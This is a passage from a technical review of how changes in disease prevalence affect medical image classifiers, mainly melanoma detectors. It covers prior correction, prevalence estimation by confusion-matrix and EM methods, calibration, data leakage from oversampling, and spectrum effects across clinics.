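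Öztürk and Çukur also varied the class ratio in training, using 4,500 nevi from ISIC 2019 and between 75 and 4,500 melanomas. As melanomas became scarcer, the ordinary classifier's AUROC fell faster than their method's, and the gap grew from 0.4 to 9.2 points. But the number of melanomas changed along with the ratio, so some of the decline would have occurred because the network had fewer melanomas to learn from. Keeping the same melanomas and changing only how often they appear in training would isolate the effect of balancing.

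More recent work on pathology images also suggests that features matter more than class frequencies. Tachibana, Nagasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification*, trained networks on class-balanced sets drawn from 185,432 images of cells from colorectal cancer patients. How well a network's features separated a cell type from the others predicted the F1 for that type much better than the size of its prevalence shift did.

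This makes sense under Bayes' rule. If a lesion's appearance is 10,000 times as common among melanomas as among benign lesions, the probability of melanoma is above 99% even at 1.76% prevalence. Prior correction changes the classification only for less clear-cut lesions.

Tachibana and colleagues' claim that separability had 412 times the influence of prevalence shift is misleading, because the figure is a ratio of two regression coefficients for measures that appear to be on different scales. Going by those coefficients, raising the separability score from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase F1 by 0.33, and raising the shift from its smallest value to its largest would change F1 by about 0.08. Their proposed separability cut-off for deciding when to apply prior correction was a weak guide, with an AUROC of 0.61. Because all the training sets were balanced by design, the study does not show whether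 training at natural class frequencies would have produced better features.

### Copies that leak into the test set

Oversampling can also make a classifier's ranking appear to improve when it hasn't. If developers copy the rare cases before splitting the data, copies of the same case can end up in both the training and test sets. If they hold out a fifth of the data for testing, a test case with one copy has an 80% chance of that copy being in the training set, and a test case with two copies has a 96% chance of at least one being there. SMOTE's synthetic cases cause a similar leak.

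Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, measured the effect of resampling before the data are split on 15 datasets of numerical features extracted from medical scans. Each model went through five-fold cross-validation, which uses each fifth of the data in turn for testing, repeated 30 times. Resampling before the split inflated AUROC by as much as 0.34 for methods that add cases and by no more than 0.042 for undersampling, although no dataset had more than four common cases for every rare one. The leak between training and test data also made the models look better calibrated.

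In a simulation with random outcomes, where no model can do better than an AUROC of 0.5, applying SMOTE before splitting the data produced AUROCs of up to 0.90. The inflation in AUROC grew by about 0.10 for each unit increase in the ratio of common to rare cases, until AUROC approached its limit of 1.

Demircioğlu reviewed 34 radiomics papers from 2023, and five appeared to contain this mistake. One published study predicted lung metastases in 9,738 patients with thyroid cancer, 212 of whom had them. Its AUROC was 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling, and Demircioğlu suggests that leakage caused the difference. Another study reported an AUROC of 0.85 for detecting bone metastases that radiologists could not see on the scans. Demircioğlu estimates that the true figure could be between 0.65 and 0.70.

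Developers can prevent this leak by splitting the data first and resampling only the training part, separately within each round of cross-validation. In skin archives that hold several photographs of the same lesion, a random split of images can leak information even without oversampling. Developers can prevent this by keeping all of a patient's images on the same side of the split.

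## Correcting a trained model for a new prevalence

A clinic that adopts a trained classifier usually cannot retrain it, and under label shift it does not need to. If the clinic knows its own prevalence, it can rescale the scores and move the threshold. If not, it can estimate the prevalence from the classifier's output on its own unlabelled images.

### When the clinic knows its prevalence

The clinic first applies prior correction, which turns each score into a probability that is right for its own patients. It then sets the threshold from the harm that each kind of error does. Godau and colleagues recommend judging the result by expected cost, the average cost of errors per case. With two classes and no cost for correct calls,

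expected cost = π · (cost of a missed melanoma) · (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) · (cost of a false alarm) · (1 − specificity).

The clinic minimizes expected cost by calling a lesion melanoma when its corrected probability exceeds Elkan's threshold, which is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a missed melanoma. If both errors cost 1, expected cost equals the error rate.

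Take a clinic where 1% of lesions are melanomas and where doctors consider one missed melanoma as bad as 20 false alarms. The threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. For the balanced model in the two-Gaussian example, that corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.83. The table compares this rule with others, counting the cost of one false alarm as 1:

| Rule | Raw threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost per 1,000 lesions |
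|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every lesion called benign | none | 0% | 100% | 200 |
| Balanced model, default threshold | 1.00 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 189 |
| Highest accuracy | 3.30 | 9.7% | 99.95% | 181 |
| Lowest expected cost | 1.80 | 57.9% | 96.4% | 120 |

The natural-frequency model's default threshold of 1.90 would also give a cost of about 120, but this is a coincidence. A prevalence of 1% with a cost ratio of 20 to 1 requires the same threshold as a prevalence of 16.8% with equal costs, which is close to the 14.2% prevalence in that model's training data.

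### Estimating prevalence from the share called positive

The share of lesions that a classifier calls melanoma is a poor estimate of prevalence because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed melanomas. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, correct for both kinds of error. With two classes, their method has four steps:

1. Measure the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate on labelled images that it did not train on.
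2. Run it on unlabelled images from the new clinic and record q, the share that it calls positive.
3. Assume label shift, so that both rates carry over and q = π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · false-positive rate.
4. Solve for the prevalence:

π = (q − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the network from the first confusion matrix, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, classifies 120 of 1,000 new lesions as melanoma. The estimated prevalence is (0.12 − 0.10)/0.70, or 2.9%. About 23 of the 120 would be melanomas and 97 would be false alarms.

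Researchers can also estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's predictions. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. It usually flags about 0.1% of patients, but one January it flags 5%. If its sensitivity is 50% and its false-positive rate is 0.05%, the true prevalence that month is 9.9%, higher than the flagged share because the detector misses half the cases.

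Besides label shift, the method assumes that the training data contain every class found in the new clinic and that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible unless sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, as they would for a coin toss. The scores need not be calibrated or even accurate. With more than two classes, the single equation becomes a system of linear equations, one for each class the classifier can predict.

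Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth as both sets of images grow. Their bound on the squared error in the estimated ratios of new to old class frequencies has the form

(C/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where n is the number of labelled images, m the number of unlabelled ones, k the number of classes, w the vector of true ratios and C a constant. The quantity σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix and measures how well the classifier separates the classes. A weak classifier therefore needs far more images, and so does a large shift. The formula itself is old: Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar one in 1966.

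The same reasoning gives a test for whether prevalence has changed. Under label shift, the share of lesions called positive stays the same if and only if prevalence does, so a clinic can compare that share with the one in the development data. A significant difference could also mean that the lesions look different from those used in development.

### Estimating prevalence from the scores

Counting positive calls treats a score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 as the same. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), use the scores themselves. Their method applies expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting a model when part of the data, here the diagnoses, is missing. It starts with the training prevalence πₛ as its estimate π̂ and repeats two updates:

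1. Apply prior correction to every score, from πₛ to the current π̂.
2. Replace π̂ with the average of the corrected scores.

The updates stop when π̂ no longer changes. Suppose that a balanced model gives 10 of 100 lesions a score of 0.95 and the other 90 a score of 0.10:

| Round | Estimate used | 0.95 becomes | 0.10 becomes | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 18.5% |
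| 2 | 18.5% | 0.81 | 0.025 | 10.3% |
| 3 | 10.3% | 0.69 | 0.013 | 8.0% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 0.62 | 0.010 | 7.1% |
| Limit | 6.25% | 0.56 | 0.007 | 6.25% |

EM converges to the prevalence that makes the observed scores most likely. The confusion-matrix formula gives the same 6.25% here because the model has only two possible scores, which carry no more information than its calls. The two methods give different estimates when lesions with the same call have different scores. EM also gives a corrected probability for every lesion.

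Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum of the likelihood rather than the global one. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) later proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the likelihood is concave in the class frequencies, so this cannot happen.

Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on an artificial two-class problem with 20 measurements per case. They trained networks on 500 cases of each class and applied them to sets of 1,000 cases with different prevalences. These are averages over ten runs:

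| True prevalence | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% |

Both methods pulled the estimate towards 50%, the training prevalence, and the confusion-matrix method pulled it further. But this comparison is probably unfair to the confusion-matrix method. At 10% prevalence, a network with about 90% sensitivity and specificity would call 18% of cases positive. This is almost exactly the "corrected" estimate, so the correction can hardly have changed anything. Saerens and colleagues computed the confusion matrix on the training set, where the network probably made few errors. Measuring sensitivity and specificity on held-out images avoids this problem.

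Accuracy was less sensitive than the prevalence estimates. At 10% prevalence, correcting with the true prevalence gave 94.0% accuracy, compared with 93.6% using EM's estimate. Correction lowered accuracy a little when prevalence had not changed, so Saerens and colleagues propose a likelihood-ratio test to decide whether to correct. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of how many times more likely the new scores are at the estimated prevalence than at the training prevalence. With two classes and no change in prevalence, it follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 6.6 only 1% of the time. In the example with 100 lesions, it is 64.5. On the artificial data, the test detected every real shift in all ten runs and gave no false alarm at 50% prevalence.

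They also tested three small medical datasets, with 50 training cases of each class and a test prevalence of 20%. EM estimated the prevalence as 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disorders. The EM correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% on diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% on liver disorders, but always predicting the more common class would have been 80% accurate. Even correcting with the true prevalence did not reach 80% on these two datasets, which suggests that the networks' uncorrected scores were poor estimates of probability.

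### Why EM needs calibrated scores

EM treats each score as the true probability of disease at the training prevalence. Modern neural networks are often overconfident, which biases the prevalence estimate. Suppose a balanced model produces only two scores, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 84.1%. If the scores are 0.841 and 0.159, they are calibrated, and EM recovers the right prevalence from a large enough sample. If they are 0.95 and 0.05, EM estimates a prevalence of 12.8% in a clinic where the true figure is 1%.

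Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, work out this kind of case exactly. For a balanced model whose sensitivity and specificity both equal a, and whose scores are c and 1 − c, their result implies

estimated prevalence − true prevalence = (c − a)(1 − 2π)/(2c − 1).

The error grows with the miscalibration, c − a, and with how far the true prevalence is from 50%. An overconfident model always shifts the estimate towards the training prevalence, as happened in Saerens and colleagues' experiments.

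Garg and colleagues prove that EM's estimate converges to the true prevalence when the scores are calibrated and the confusion matrix is invertible, even if the model doesn't extract all the information in the image.

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant T. This cannot help if a model favours one class across the board, since a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is. Alexandari and colleagues therefore add a constant for each class, which they call bias-corrected temperature scaling. With two classes it amounts to

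logit(calibrated p) = logit(p)/T + b.

Their full procedure has four steps:

1. Fit T and b on labelled images held out from training.
2. Average the calibrated scores on those images and take the result as the source prevalence.
3. Run EM on the calibrated scores from the new clinic, starting from that average.
4. Apply prior correction from the source prevalence to the estimate.

The second step ensures that EM leaves the estimate unchanged when the new images come from the same population. If the share of positive labels were used instead, EM would estimate a shift that had not occurred whenever the average score differed from that share. The procedure also suits a label-balanced model. If the held-out images have their natural class frequencies, the constant b corrects for the effect of balancing on the scores without the developer having to know its size. This is useful because class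 weights and oversampling often change a neural network's scores by less than the theory predicts.

Alexandari and colleagues tested the procedure on photographs of retinas, which a network graded for diabetic eye disease on a scale from healthy to severe. Disease prevalence was 27% in the original data, and they resampled the test images to change it. The table shows the median gain in accuracy from EM with 1,500 labelled images for calibration:

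| Calibration before EM | Prevalence raised to 50% | Prevalence lowered to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Temperature only | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |
| Temperature and class constants | 4.6 points | 3.7 points |

Which estimator was more accurate also depended on calibration. On CIFAR-10, under the largest shifts and with 8,000 images, uncalibrated EM estimated the frequency ratios with a mean squared error of 0.0080. The error was 0.0009 for a confusion-matrix method that averages the classifier's scores instead of counting its predicted labels, and 0.0002 for EM after bias-corrected calibration.

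Garg and colleagues attribute EM's remaining advantage to information that a confusion matrix discards. When they calibrated a model using only its confusion matrix, EM performed about as well as the confusion-matrix method. With finer calibration, EM's mean squared error was between a tenth and a half of the confusion-matrix method's. Similarly, in the two-Gaussian example with 1,000 unlabelled lesions at 1% prevalence, the estimate has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points if the clinic counts positive calls at the balanced threshold, and about 0.8 points if it uses exact scores.

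### Why low prevalence is hard to estimate

Neither standard error is small relative to the 1% prevalence being estimated. A clinic that estimates prevalence by counting positive calls could easily get 4%, or a negative number, which users of the method set to zero. If pathology and follow-up had established the diagnoses of the same 1,000 lesions, counting the melanomas would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

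More unlabelled images reduce this random error, but they do nothing about an error in the assumed specificity. Suppose that the clinic assumes sensitivity and specificity of 0.841, while the true specificity is 0.830. If none of its patients has melanoma, the classifier still calls 17.0% of lesions positive. The formula gives

π = (0.170 − 0.159)/(0.841 + 0.841 − 1) = 1.6%.

A 1.1-point drop in specificity is thus indistinguishable from a melanoma prevalence higher than that of ISIC 2024 and close to that of ISIC 2020. A difference of this size can arise without any change in the images, because specificity measured on 1,100 benign lesions has a standard error of 1.1 points.

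Whether EM does better depends on why specificity fell. If every benign lesion scores slightly higher than before, perhaps because of a different camera, EM on the exact scores would estimate about 0.3%, because it relies mainly on very high scores, which remain rare among benign lesions. But if 1.6% of the benign lesions belong to a new type that looks just like melanoma, EM counts them all as melanomas and also estimates 1.6%, since no method that uses only the scores could distinguish them from melanomas.

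An inaccurate prevalence estimate may still be good enough for setting a threshold. In the clinic with 1% prevalence and a 20-to-1 cost ratio, an estimate of 2.6% would put the raw threshold at 1.31. The cost would be 143 per 1,000 lesions, compared with 120 at the best threshold and 189 for the uncorrected balanced model. The error would affect the predicted probabilities more, since most lesions would be assigned more than twice their true risk. For clinics with rare disease, medical records or a cancer registry may therefore give a safer estimate than the classifier's output.

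### Thirty medical imaging tasks

Godau and colleagues combined these pieces into a workflow and tested it on 30 public classification tasks. The images came from laparoscopy, endoscopy of the stomach and bowel, capsule endoscopy, MRI, X-ray, retinal photography and microscopy, but not from dermoscopy.

Their setup closely matches the case of a label-balanced model used in a clinic where the disease is rarer than in the training data. They trained each network with balanced sampling, then tested it on a balanced test set and on increasingly imbalanced ones. For a two-class task, the largest imbalance, 10 to 1, means a prevalence of 9.1% if the positive class is the rare one.

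The workflow has five steps:

1. Check that the disease causes the image, and estimate the deployment prevalence from medical records, epidemiology or the model's output.
2. Recalibrate the scores for that prevalence.
3. Put the same prevalence into the formula for expected cost.
4. Give each case the classification with the lowest expected cost.
5. Validate the result on real data from the new clinic.

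For the second step, they fit the same T and b as Alexandari and colleagues, but weight the labelled calibration images so that they represent the new clinic. Each image of class k counts

w(k) = (share of class k in deployment) / (share of class k in the calibration data).

Recalibrating a model from the 1.76% prevalence of ISIC 2020 to a clinic's 10% would mean weighting each melanoma by 5.7 and each benign lesion by 0.92. With two classes, recalibration fits only two numbers, T and a constant, so these weights keep their effect, whereas class weights in a large network can lose theirs. If the original scores were already calibrated, the fit would return T = 1 and the constant from prior correction.

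Weighted recalibration kept the calibration error close to zero up to a ratio of 10 to 1. Temperature scaling alone did not, because it has no constant term to adjust for the change in prevalence. On the 24 two-class tasks, recalibrating and then choosing the more probable class cut the error rate by an average of 25% relative to the uncorrected networks. Once the scores were calibrated, maximising accuracy no longer required the kind of tuned threshold that had failed to transfer. Choosing the more probable class still did not maximise F1 or MCC.

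Recalibration does not make accuracy on a balanced test set a better forecast of accuracy in the clinic. The largest gap between the two accuracies was 0.18 for uncorrected networks and 0.41 for recalibrated ones. A weak classifier may be little better than chance on equal classes, but after recalibration it can exceed 90% accuracy at a ratio of 10 to 1 by nearly always choosing the common class. Expected cost, calculated with the deployment prevalence, gave a reliable forecast.

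The 25% reduction comes from favourable conditions. The researchers created each shift by subsampling, which leaves the appearance of each class unchanged, and they supplied the true prevalence. When they added random errors to that prevalence, the decisions remained close to optimal, but they had set a minimum of 0.01 for each class before rescaling. A ratio of 10 to 1 is also mild for screening, where a melanoma prevalence of 1% would mean 99 benign lesions for each melanoma.

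Godau and colleagues surveyed 53 studies that had used the same datasets and found only one that mentioned recalibration. About three quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions, and presumably just chose the class with the highest score.

The 2023 experiments left open whether the first step could work without outside information. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) concludes from an extended study of 30 tasks that developers can estimate prevalence accurately and reliably from the data. The revised workflow requires neither the original training data nor labels from the new clinic. Godau's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Lifelong Machine Learning for Biomedical Image Classification*, presents it as a way for deployed systems to detect and adapt to changes automatically. Automatic adaptation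 would be risky for melanoma screening, where a one-point drop in specificity can look like a sharp rise in prevalence.

### Adapting to a batch of images

Another approach combines several classifiers, each suited to a different class mix, without estimating prevalence. *Test-time Adaptation with Calibration of Medical Image Classification Nets* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used it to grade liver fibrosis and COVID-19 severity from CT scans. The method is closely related to SADE's weighted experts.

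The method trains one classifier for each disease stage, as if that stage were much more common than the others. The classifiers share their early layers and differ only in the last ones. During training, each classifier adds an offset to its log-odds, like the one in logit adjustment, to convert between the real class mix and the one it assumes. At the new hospital, all classifiers start with equal weights. The method then adjusts these weights, as in SADE, to make the combined predictions agree on two altered copies of each scan, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

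The method assumes that predictions are most stable when the weights suit the hospital's class mix. This is plausible but has no guarantee comparable to those for EM or the confusion-matrix method. The method also needs a batch of scans large enough to reflect that mix, so it cannot adapt to a single patient.

Accuracy improved on all three test sets, also compared with TADE, an earlier version of SADE:

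| Test set | Cases | No adaptation | TADE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver fibrosis, hospital A | 99 | 52.5% | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Liver fibrosis, hospital B | 50 | 40.7% | 47.3% | 50.7% |
| COVID-19 severity | 370 | 36.2% | 38.3% | 40.2% |

At hospital B, the ten-point gain amounts to five patients. Average AUROC also rose, by 2.7 to 4.6 points. Prior correction cannot change AUROC in a two-class model, so part of this gain may come from combining several classifiers. The mix of stages within each group may also have contributed, since the researchers merged five or six stages into two groups to calculate AUROC.

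Ma and colleagues attribute the original network's poor results at the two liver hospitals to label shift, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Performance fell by 12.9% and 27.5% on the Obuchowski index, a ranking measure they chose because class frequencies do not bias it. Pure label shift should have left the index roughly unchanged, so the scans or patients probably differed in other ways, unless the drops were due to chance in such small samples. In support of their explanation, performance at hospital A did improve when they resampled the training data to match its class mix.

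### Models with no known training prevalence

All these corrections need a starting prevalence, which a general-purpose model that classifies cases without training on the task does not have. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, study this problem for typed decision models, which return probabilities over a user-supplied list of options. They substitute the implicit prior, which is the model's average prediction on a development set and requires no labels, and run EM from that value.

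One test of the correction used Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026, and five sets of short texts whose class frequencies were varied. The correction lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev was initially worst calibrated. It had no significant effect on the other three. Recalibration with labelled examples reduced the error much further.

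With an implicit prior, EM estimates no change in prevalence when nothing has changed, but the estimated prevalence can still be wrong. If a general image model gave the lesions in an archive an average melanoma probability of 30% when only 10% were melanomas, EM would estimate 30% for a clinic with the same patients. A later rise to 40% would suggest that melanoma had become more common there, but would not show how common it was. Iqbal and colleagues note that EM is not a consistent estimator for a miscalibrated model, although in their simulations it usually came much closer to the true class frequencies than no correction did.

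EM also cannot recover an option that the model gives zero probability, because rescaling zero leaves it at zero. Jev gave the correct answer a probability of exactly zero in 0.4% to 7% of test cases, depending on the dataset.

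## When more than the prevalence changes between clinics

Prior correction and most estimates of prevalence rely on label shift, under which a classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same across clinics. In practice, both often change with prevalence, because the factors that make melanoma rarer in a clinic also affect which lesions its doctors see.

### A different mix of benign lesions

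Patients usually reach a specialist because another doctor found a mole suspicious. Many of the specialist's benign lesions are therefore atypical moles that resemble melanoma, while a family doctor also sees plenty of plainly harmless ones. Suppose that a classifier has a specificity of 75% on atypical lesions and 95% on ordinary ones. If a is the atypical share of benign lesions, then

specificity = 0.75a + 0.95(1 − a).

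This gives 83% for a specialist whose benign lesions are 60% atypical, and 93% for a family doctor with 10%. The classifier treats each kind of lesion identically in both places. The table assumes that its sensitivity is 85% everywhere, and compares the family practice with what a developer would predict from the specialist's results under label shift:

| | Specialist | Family practice, predicted | Family practice, actual |
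|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Specificity | 83% | 83% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 83.4% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 84% | 84% | 89% |
| PPV | 56% | 9% | 20% |

Accuracy measured in real clinics therefore need not fall on one straight line when plotted against prevalence, and even balanced accuracy can change. Here the classifier does better than expected when it moves from the specialist to the family practice, and it would do worse than expected by the same amount if it were validated in the family practice and then used by the specialist.

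Prevalence estimates are affected more. The classifier labels only 8.6% of the lesions seen by the family doctor as melanoma, about half the 17% false-alarm rate measured at the specialist's clinic. The confusion-matrix formula therefore gives a prevalence of −12%. If the clinic sets this to zero, prior correction gives every lesion a zero probability of melanoma.

Finer labels could make the method work. If atypical and ordinary lesions each look the same in both clinics, label shift holds for three classes (melanoma, atypical, ordinary) even though it fails for two. A developer whose training labels separate the two benign kinds could estimate the frequency of each of the three classes and correct for all of them. But each added class leaves fewer labelled images per class, and nobody can list every way in which benign lesions differ.

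Sensitivity can change as well. Melanomas in a family practice may be earlier and less obvious than those that reach a specialist. If sensitivity there were 70% instead of 85%, the classifier would miss twice as many melanomas, but at 2% prevalence its accuracy would fall by only 0.3 percentage points.

### How other diagnostic tests behave

Doctors call this the spectrum effect, and it also affects diagnostic tests other than image classifiers. In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses. They left out case–control studies, in which researchers choose the ratio of sick to healthy people. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence with the quarter with the lowest. For patients with the disease, the odds of a correct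 result were 1.47 times as high in the high-prevalence studies as in the low-prevalence ones. For patients without it, they were 0.47 times as high. By these ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at low prevalence would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity at high prevalence.

An earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses also found lower specificity at higher prevalence, but no consistent pattern for sensitivity. Murad and colleagues note that some of the changes reported in that analysis reached 40 percentage points.

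*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reproduces the pattern with a simple model that treats disease as a continuous trait and counts anyone above a fixed cut-off as ill. Lowering the population's average makes the disease rarer. It also moves most healthy people further from the cut-off, where the test seldom errs, so specificity rises. The people who are still ill are closer to the cut-off, so sensitivity falls. A test developed in hospital should therefore have lower sensitivity and higher specificity when family doctors use it for screening.

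Not all of this applies to a melanoma classifier. Murad and colleagues could not rule out that studies used different thresholds for a positive result, and a lower threshold in high-prevalence settings would produce the same pattern. That explanation does not apply to a classifier with a fixed threshold. An imperfect reference diagnosis is another possible cause, and it does apply to skin images.

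### The mix of skin conditions at Stanford

The most direct evidence on skin images comes from *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024), which tested a model that sorts photographs into 419 conditions. The 2,500 test cases came from Stanford Health Care, which had supplied none of the model's training data. They were from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the 2025 journal version. Three dermatologists reviewed each case to provide the reference diagnosis. The study measured top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's three highest-scoring conditions included that diagnosis.

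Accuracy was 73.6% on photographs taken by clinicians and 70.7% on those from patients. The model's errors were significantly associated with the category of condition, but not with age, sex or skin type. Infections such as shingles and ringworm were more common at Stanford than in the development data, while acne, eczema and moles were less common.

Rikhye and colleagues then resampled the Stanford cases to match the development data's mix of conditions. The classifier's accuracy rose by 10.0 points on clinic photographs and 8.4 on patient photographs. The resampled cases do not seem to have been easier in general, because the Stanford dermatologists' accuracy changed by less than two points.

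A comparison in the opposite direction suggests that label shift across hundreds of classes explains only part of the gap. On held-out cases from the development sources, the model's accuracy was 82.6%. Resampling those cases to match Stanford's mix of conditions lowered it only to 78.9%, still 5.3 points above its accuracy on Stanford's clinic photographs and 8.2 points above its accuracy on patient photographs. Under pure label shift, accuracy on each condition would be the same in both places, and matching the mix in either direction would close the whole gap. By this comparison, the mix accounts for 41% of the gap for clinic photographs and 31% for patient photographs. Something else about the Stanford cases probably made the same conditions harder to recognise.

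To adapt the model, Rikhye and colleagues set aside 20% of the Stanford cases and tested on the rest:

| Change to the model | Clinic photographs | Patient photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Scores recalibrated | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrained on development data with Stanford's mix, then recalibrated | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Retrained with randomly chosen Stanford cases added | 74.2% | 77.1% |
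| Retrained with Stanford cases of under-represented conditions added | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| The same, then recalibrated | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| Last layer alone fine-tuned with those cases | 84.8% | 83.4% |
| The same, then recalibrated | 85.9% | 84.2% |

Recalibration alone gained 4 points on clinic photographs and 8 on patient photographs. It could change which conditions ranked in the top three because it used a separate temperature for each of 12 categories of condition; a single temperature would have kept the order the same. Fitting the temperatures took labelled Stanford cases, so a clinic that knows only its mix of conditions could not repeat the step exactly. Rikhye and colleagues describe the step as needing no additional training data, which is true in that the network was not retrained.

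Retraining on development data with the right mix added at most 1.3 points to this, well within the margin of error. The large gains came from choosing which Stanford cases to add. Rikhye and colleagues favoured cases of conditions that were scarce in the development data, which gave 9.5 points more on clinic photographs than adding cases at random. Fine-tuning the last layer worked as well as retraining the whole network, much as Kang and colleagues found for everyday photographs. The last four rows have confidence intervals of about five points either way, so their order means little.

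### Diseases that the training data lack

Although the Stanford model could name 419 conditions, its training cases covered only 204 as the main diagnosis. Label shift does not cover a disease that is missing from the training data. Prior correction cannot help, because it would have to divide by the disease's training frequency, which is zero. Nor can weighting the training images, because none of them show the disease. The problem is harder to see in a two-class melanoma model, because an unfamiliar rash falls into the benign class and changes what that class looks like.

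The 2019 ISIC challenge deliberately tested algorithms on diagnoses absent from their training data. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes 129 image-only algorithms from 64 teams. The teams trained on eight diagnoses and knew that the 8,238 test images would include others, such as scars, eczema and psoriasis, which the algorithms should flag as a ninth category. The algorithms almost never did. On average, the best 25 classified 47.1% of the images in this ninth category as malignant, mostly as basal cell carcinoma, which is often pink, like scars and inflamed skin. Expert dermatologists recognised 26% of the cases they saw from outside the eight diagnoses, compared with 6% for the algorithms.

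Results also differed between hospitals. The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy (here the average sensitivity over all the diagnoses) of 82.0% on test images from the Vienna collection and 58.8% on those from Barcelona. A change in prevalence cannot explain this, since balanced accuracy gives every diagnosis the same weight. Barcelona had supplied about half of the training images, so it was not unfamiliar, but its lesions were harder to diagnose.

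The untrained diagnoses accounted for only a small part of the difference. The median balanced accuracy over all submissions was 68% for Vienna, 49% for Barcelona without the untrained category, and 42% for Barcelona with it. Adding a ninth class that the algorithms nearly always get wrong would by itself lower an average of 49% to about 44%.

The test set also had images from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina, which had contributed no training data. These are probably the images that Combalia and colleagues label "external". The best 25 algorithms found 75% of the melanomas in the external images, compared with 70% in those from Barcelona, so images from a new country were not necessarily harder to classify than difficult cases from a familiar hospital.

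The algorithms recognised 99% of the nevi from one Vienna source but none of the melanomas. This source appears to be the follow-up archive, and only 0.6% of the archive's images in HAM10000 show melanoma. There may have been very few melanomas to find, but the networks probably missed them because they had learned to treat the archive's camera system as a sign of a benign lesion. This shortcut would fail at a clinic that used the same cameras but saw more melanomas.

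In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026), Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues tested whether a network trained on skin cancer had learned anything useful about other diseases. They trained the network on HAM10000 and ISIC 2019, froze its features and fitted a new linear classifier to them for each test dataset. Balanced accuracy was 0.62 on cancer images like those used in training. On SCIN, which consists mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions outside the training data, it was 0.21 over seven broad categories, where guessing would give 0.14.

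The new classifier had labels for the SCIN categories, so the failure came from the features. Kunwor and colleagues checked this without any classifier by counting how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours shared its label. With the cancer network's features, the share was 0.42 above chance on cancer images but only 0.06 above chance on SCIN, compared with 0.23 on SCIN for DermLIP, a model trained on a much broader range of skin conditions. With ten labelled examples per category, DermLIP reached a balanced accuracy of 0.41, while the cancer network stayed at 0.19.

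The fall from 0.62 to 0.21 nevertheless overstates the effect of the new diseases. Three other models, none specialised in these cancer images, also lost 0.16 to 0.18 between the two tasks, so the SCIN task is harder for all four models. The images also changed, from dermoscopic images to ordinary photographs taken by members of the public. These differences weaken the conclusion that disease matters more than skin tone. Kunwor and colleagues measured the effect of skin tone within one dataset, as the difference between the best and worst of three groups, and found gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 with no consistent direction. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and a best-minus-worst gap is positive even when the groups do not truly differ.

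### Telling the kinds of shift apart

A clinic that mistakes one kind of shift for another can make its classifier worse. In the two-Gaussian example, the natural-frequency model has a threshold of 1.90. If a new camera raises every raw score by 0.5 while prevalence stays at 14.2%, accuracy falls from 91.0% to 89.2%. More lesions now score above the threshold, so the confusion-matrix formula wrongly estimates prevalence at 28%. Correcting for that estimate lowers the threshold to 1.47, when it should have risen to 2.40, and accuracy drops to 83.6%.

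Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, propose a way to avoid this without labels from the new clinic. It compares a set of reference images with the new ones in two respects: the classifier's output, and features from a separate network that learned from images without any diagnoses. The separate network matters because a classifier trained to find pneumonia may ignore the traces that a scanner leaves. The procedure has five steps:

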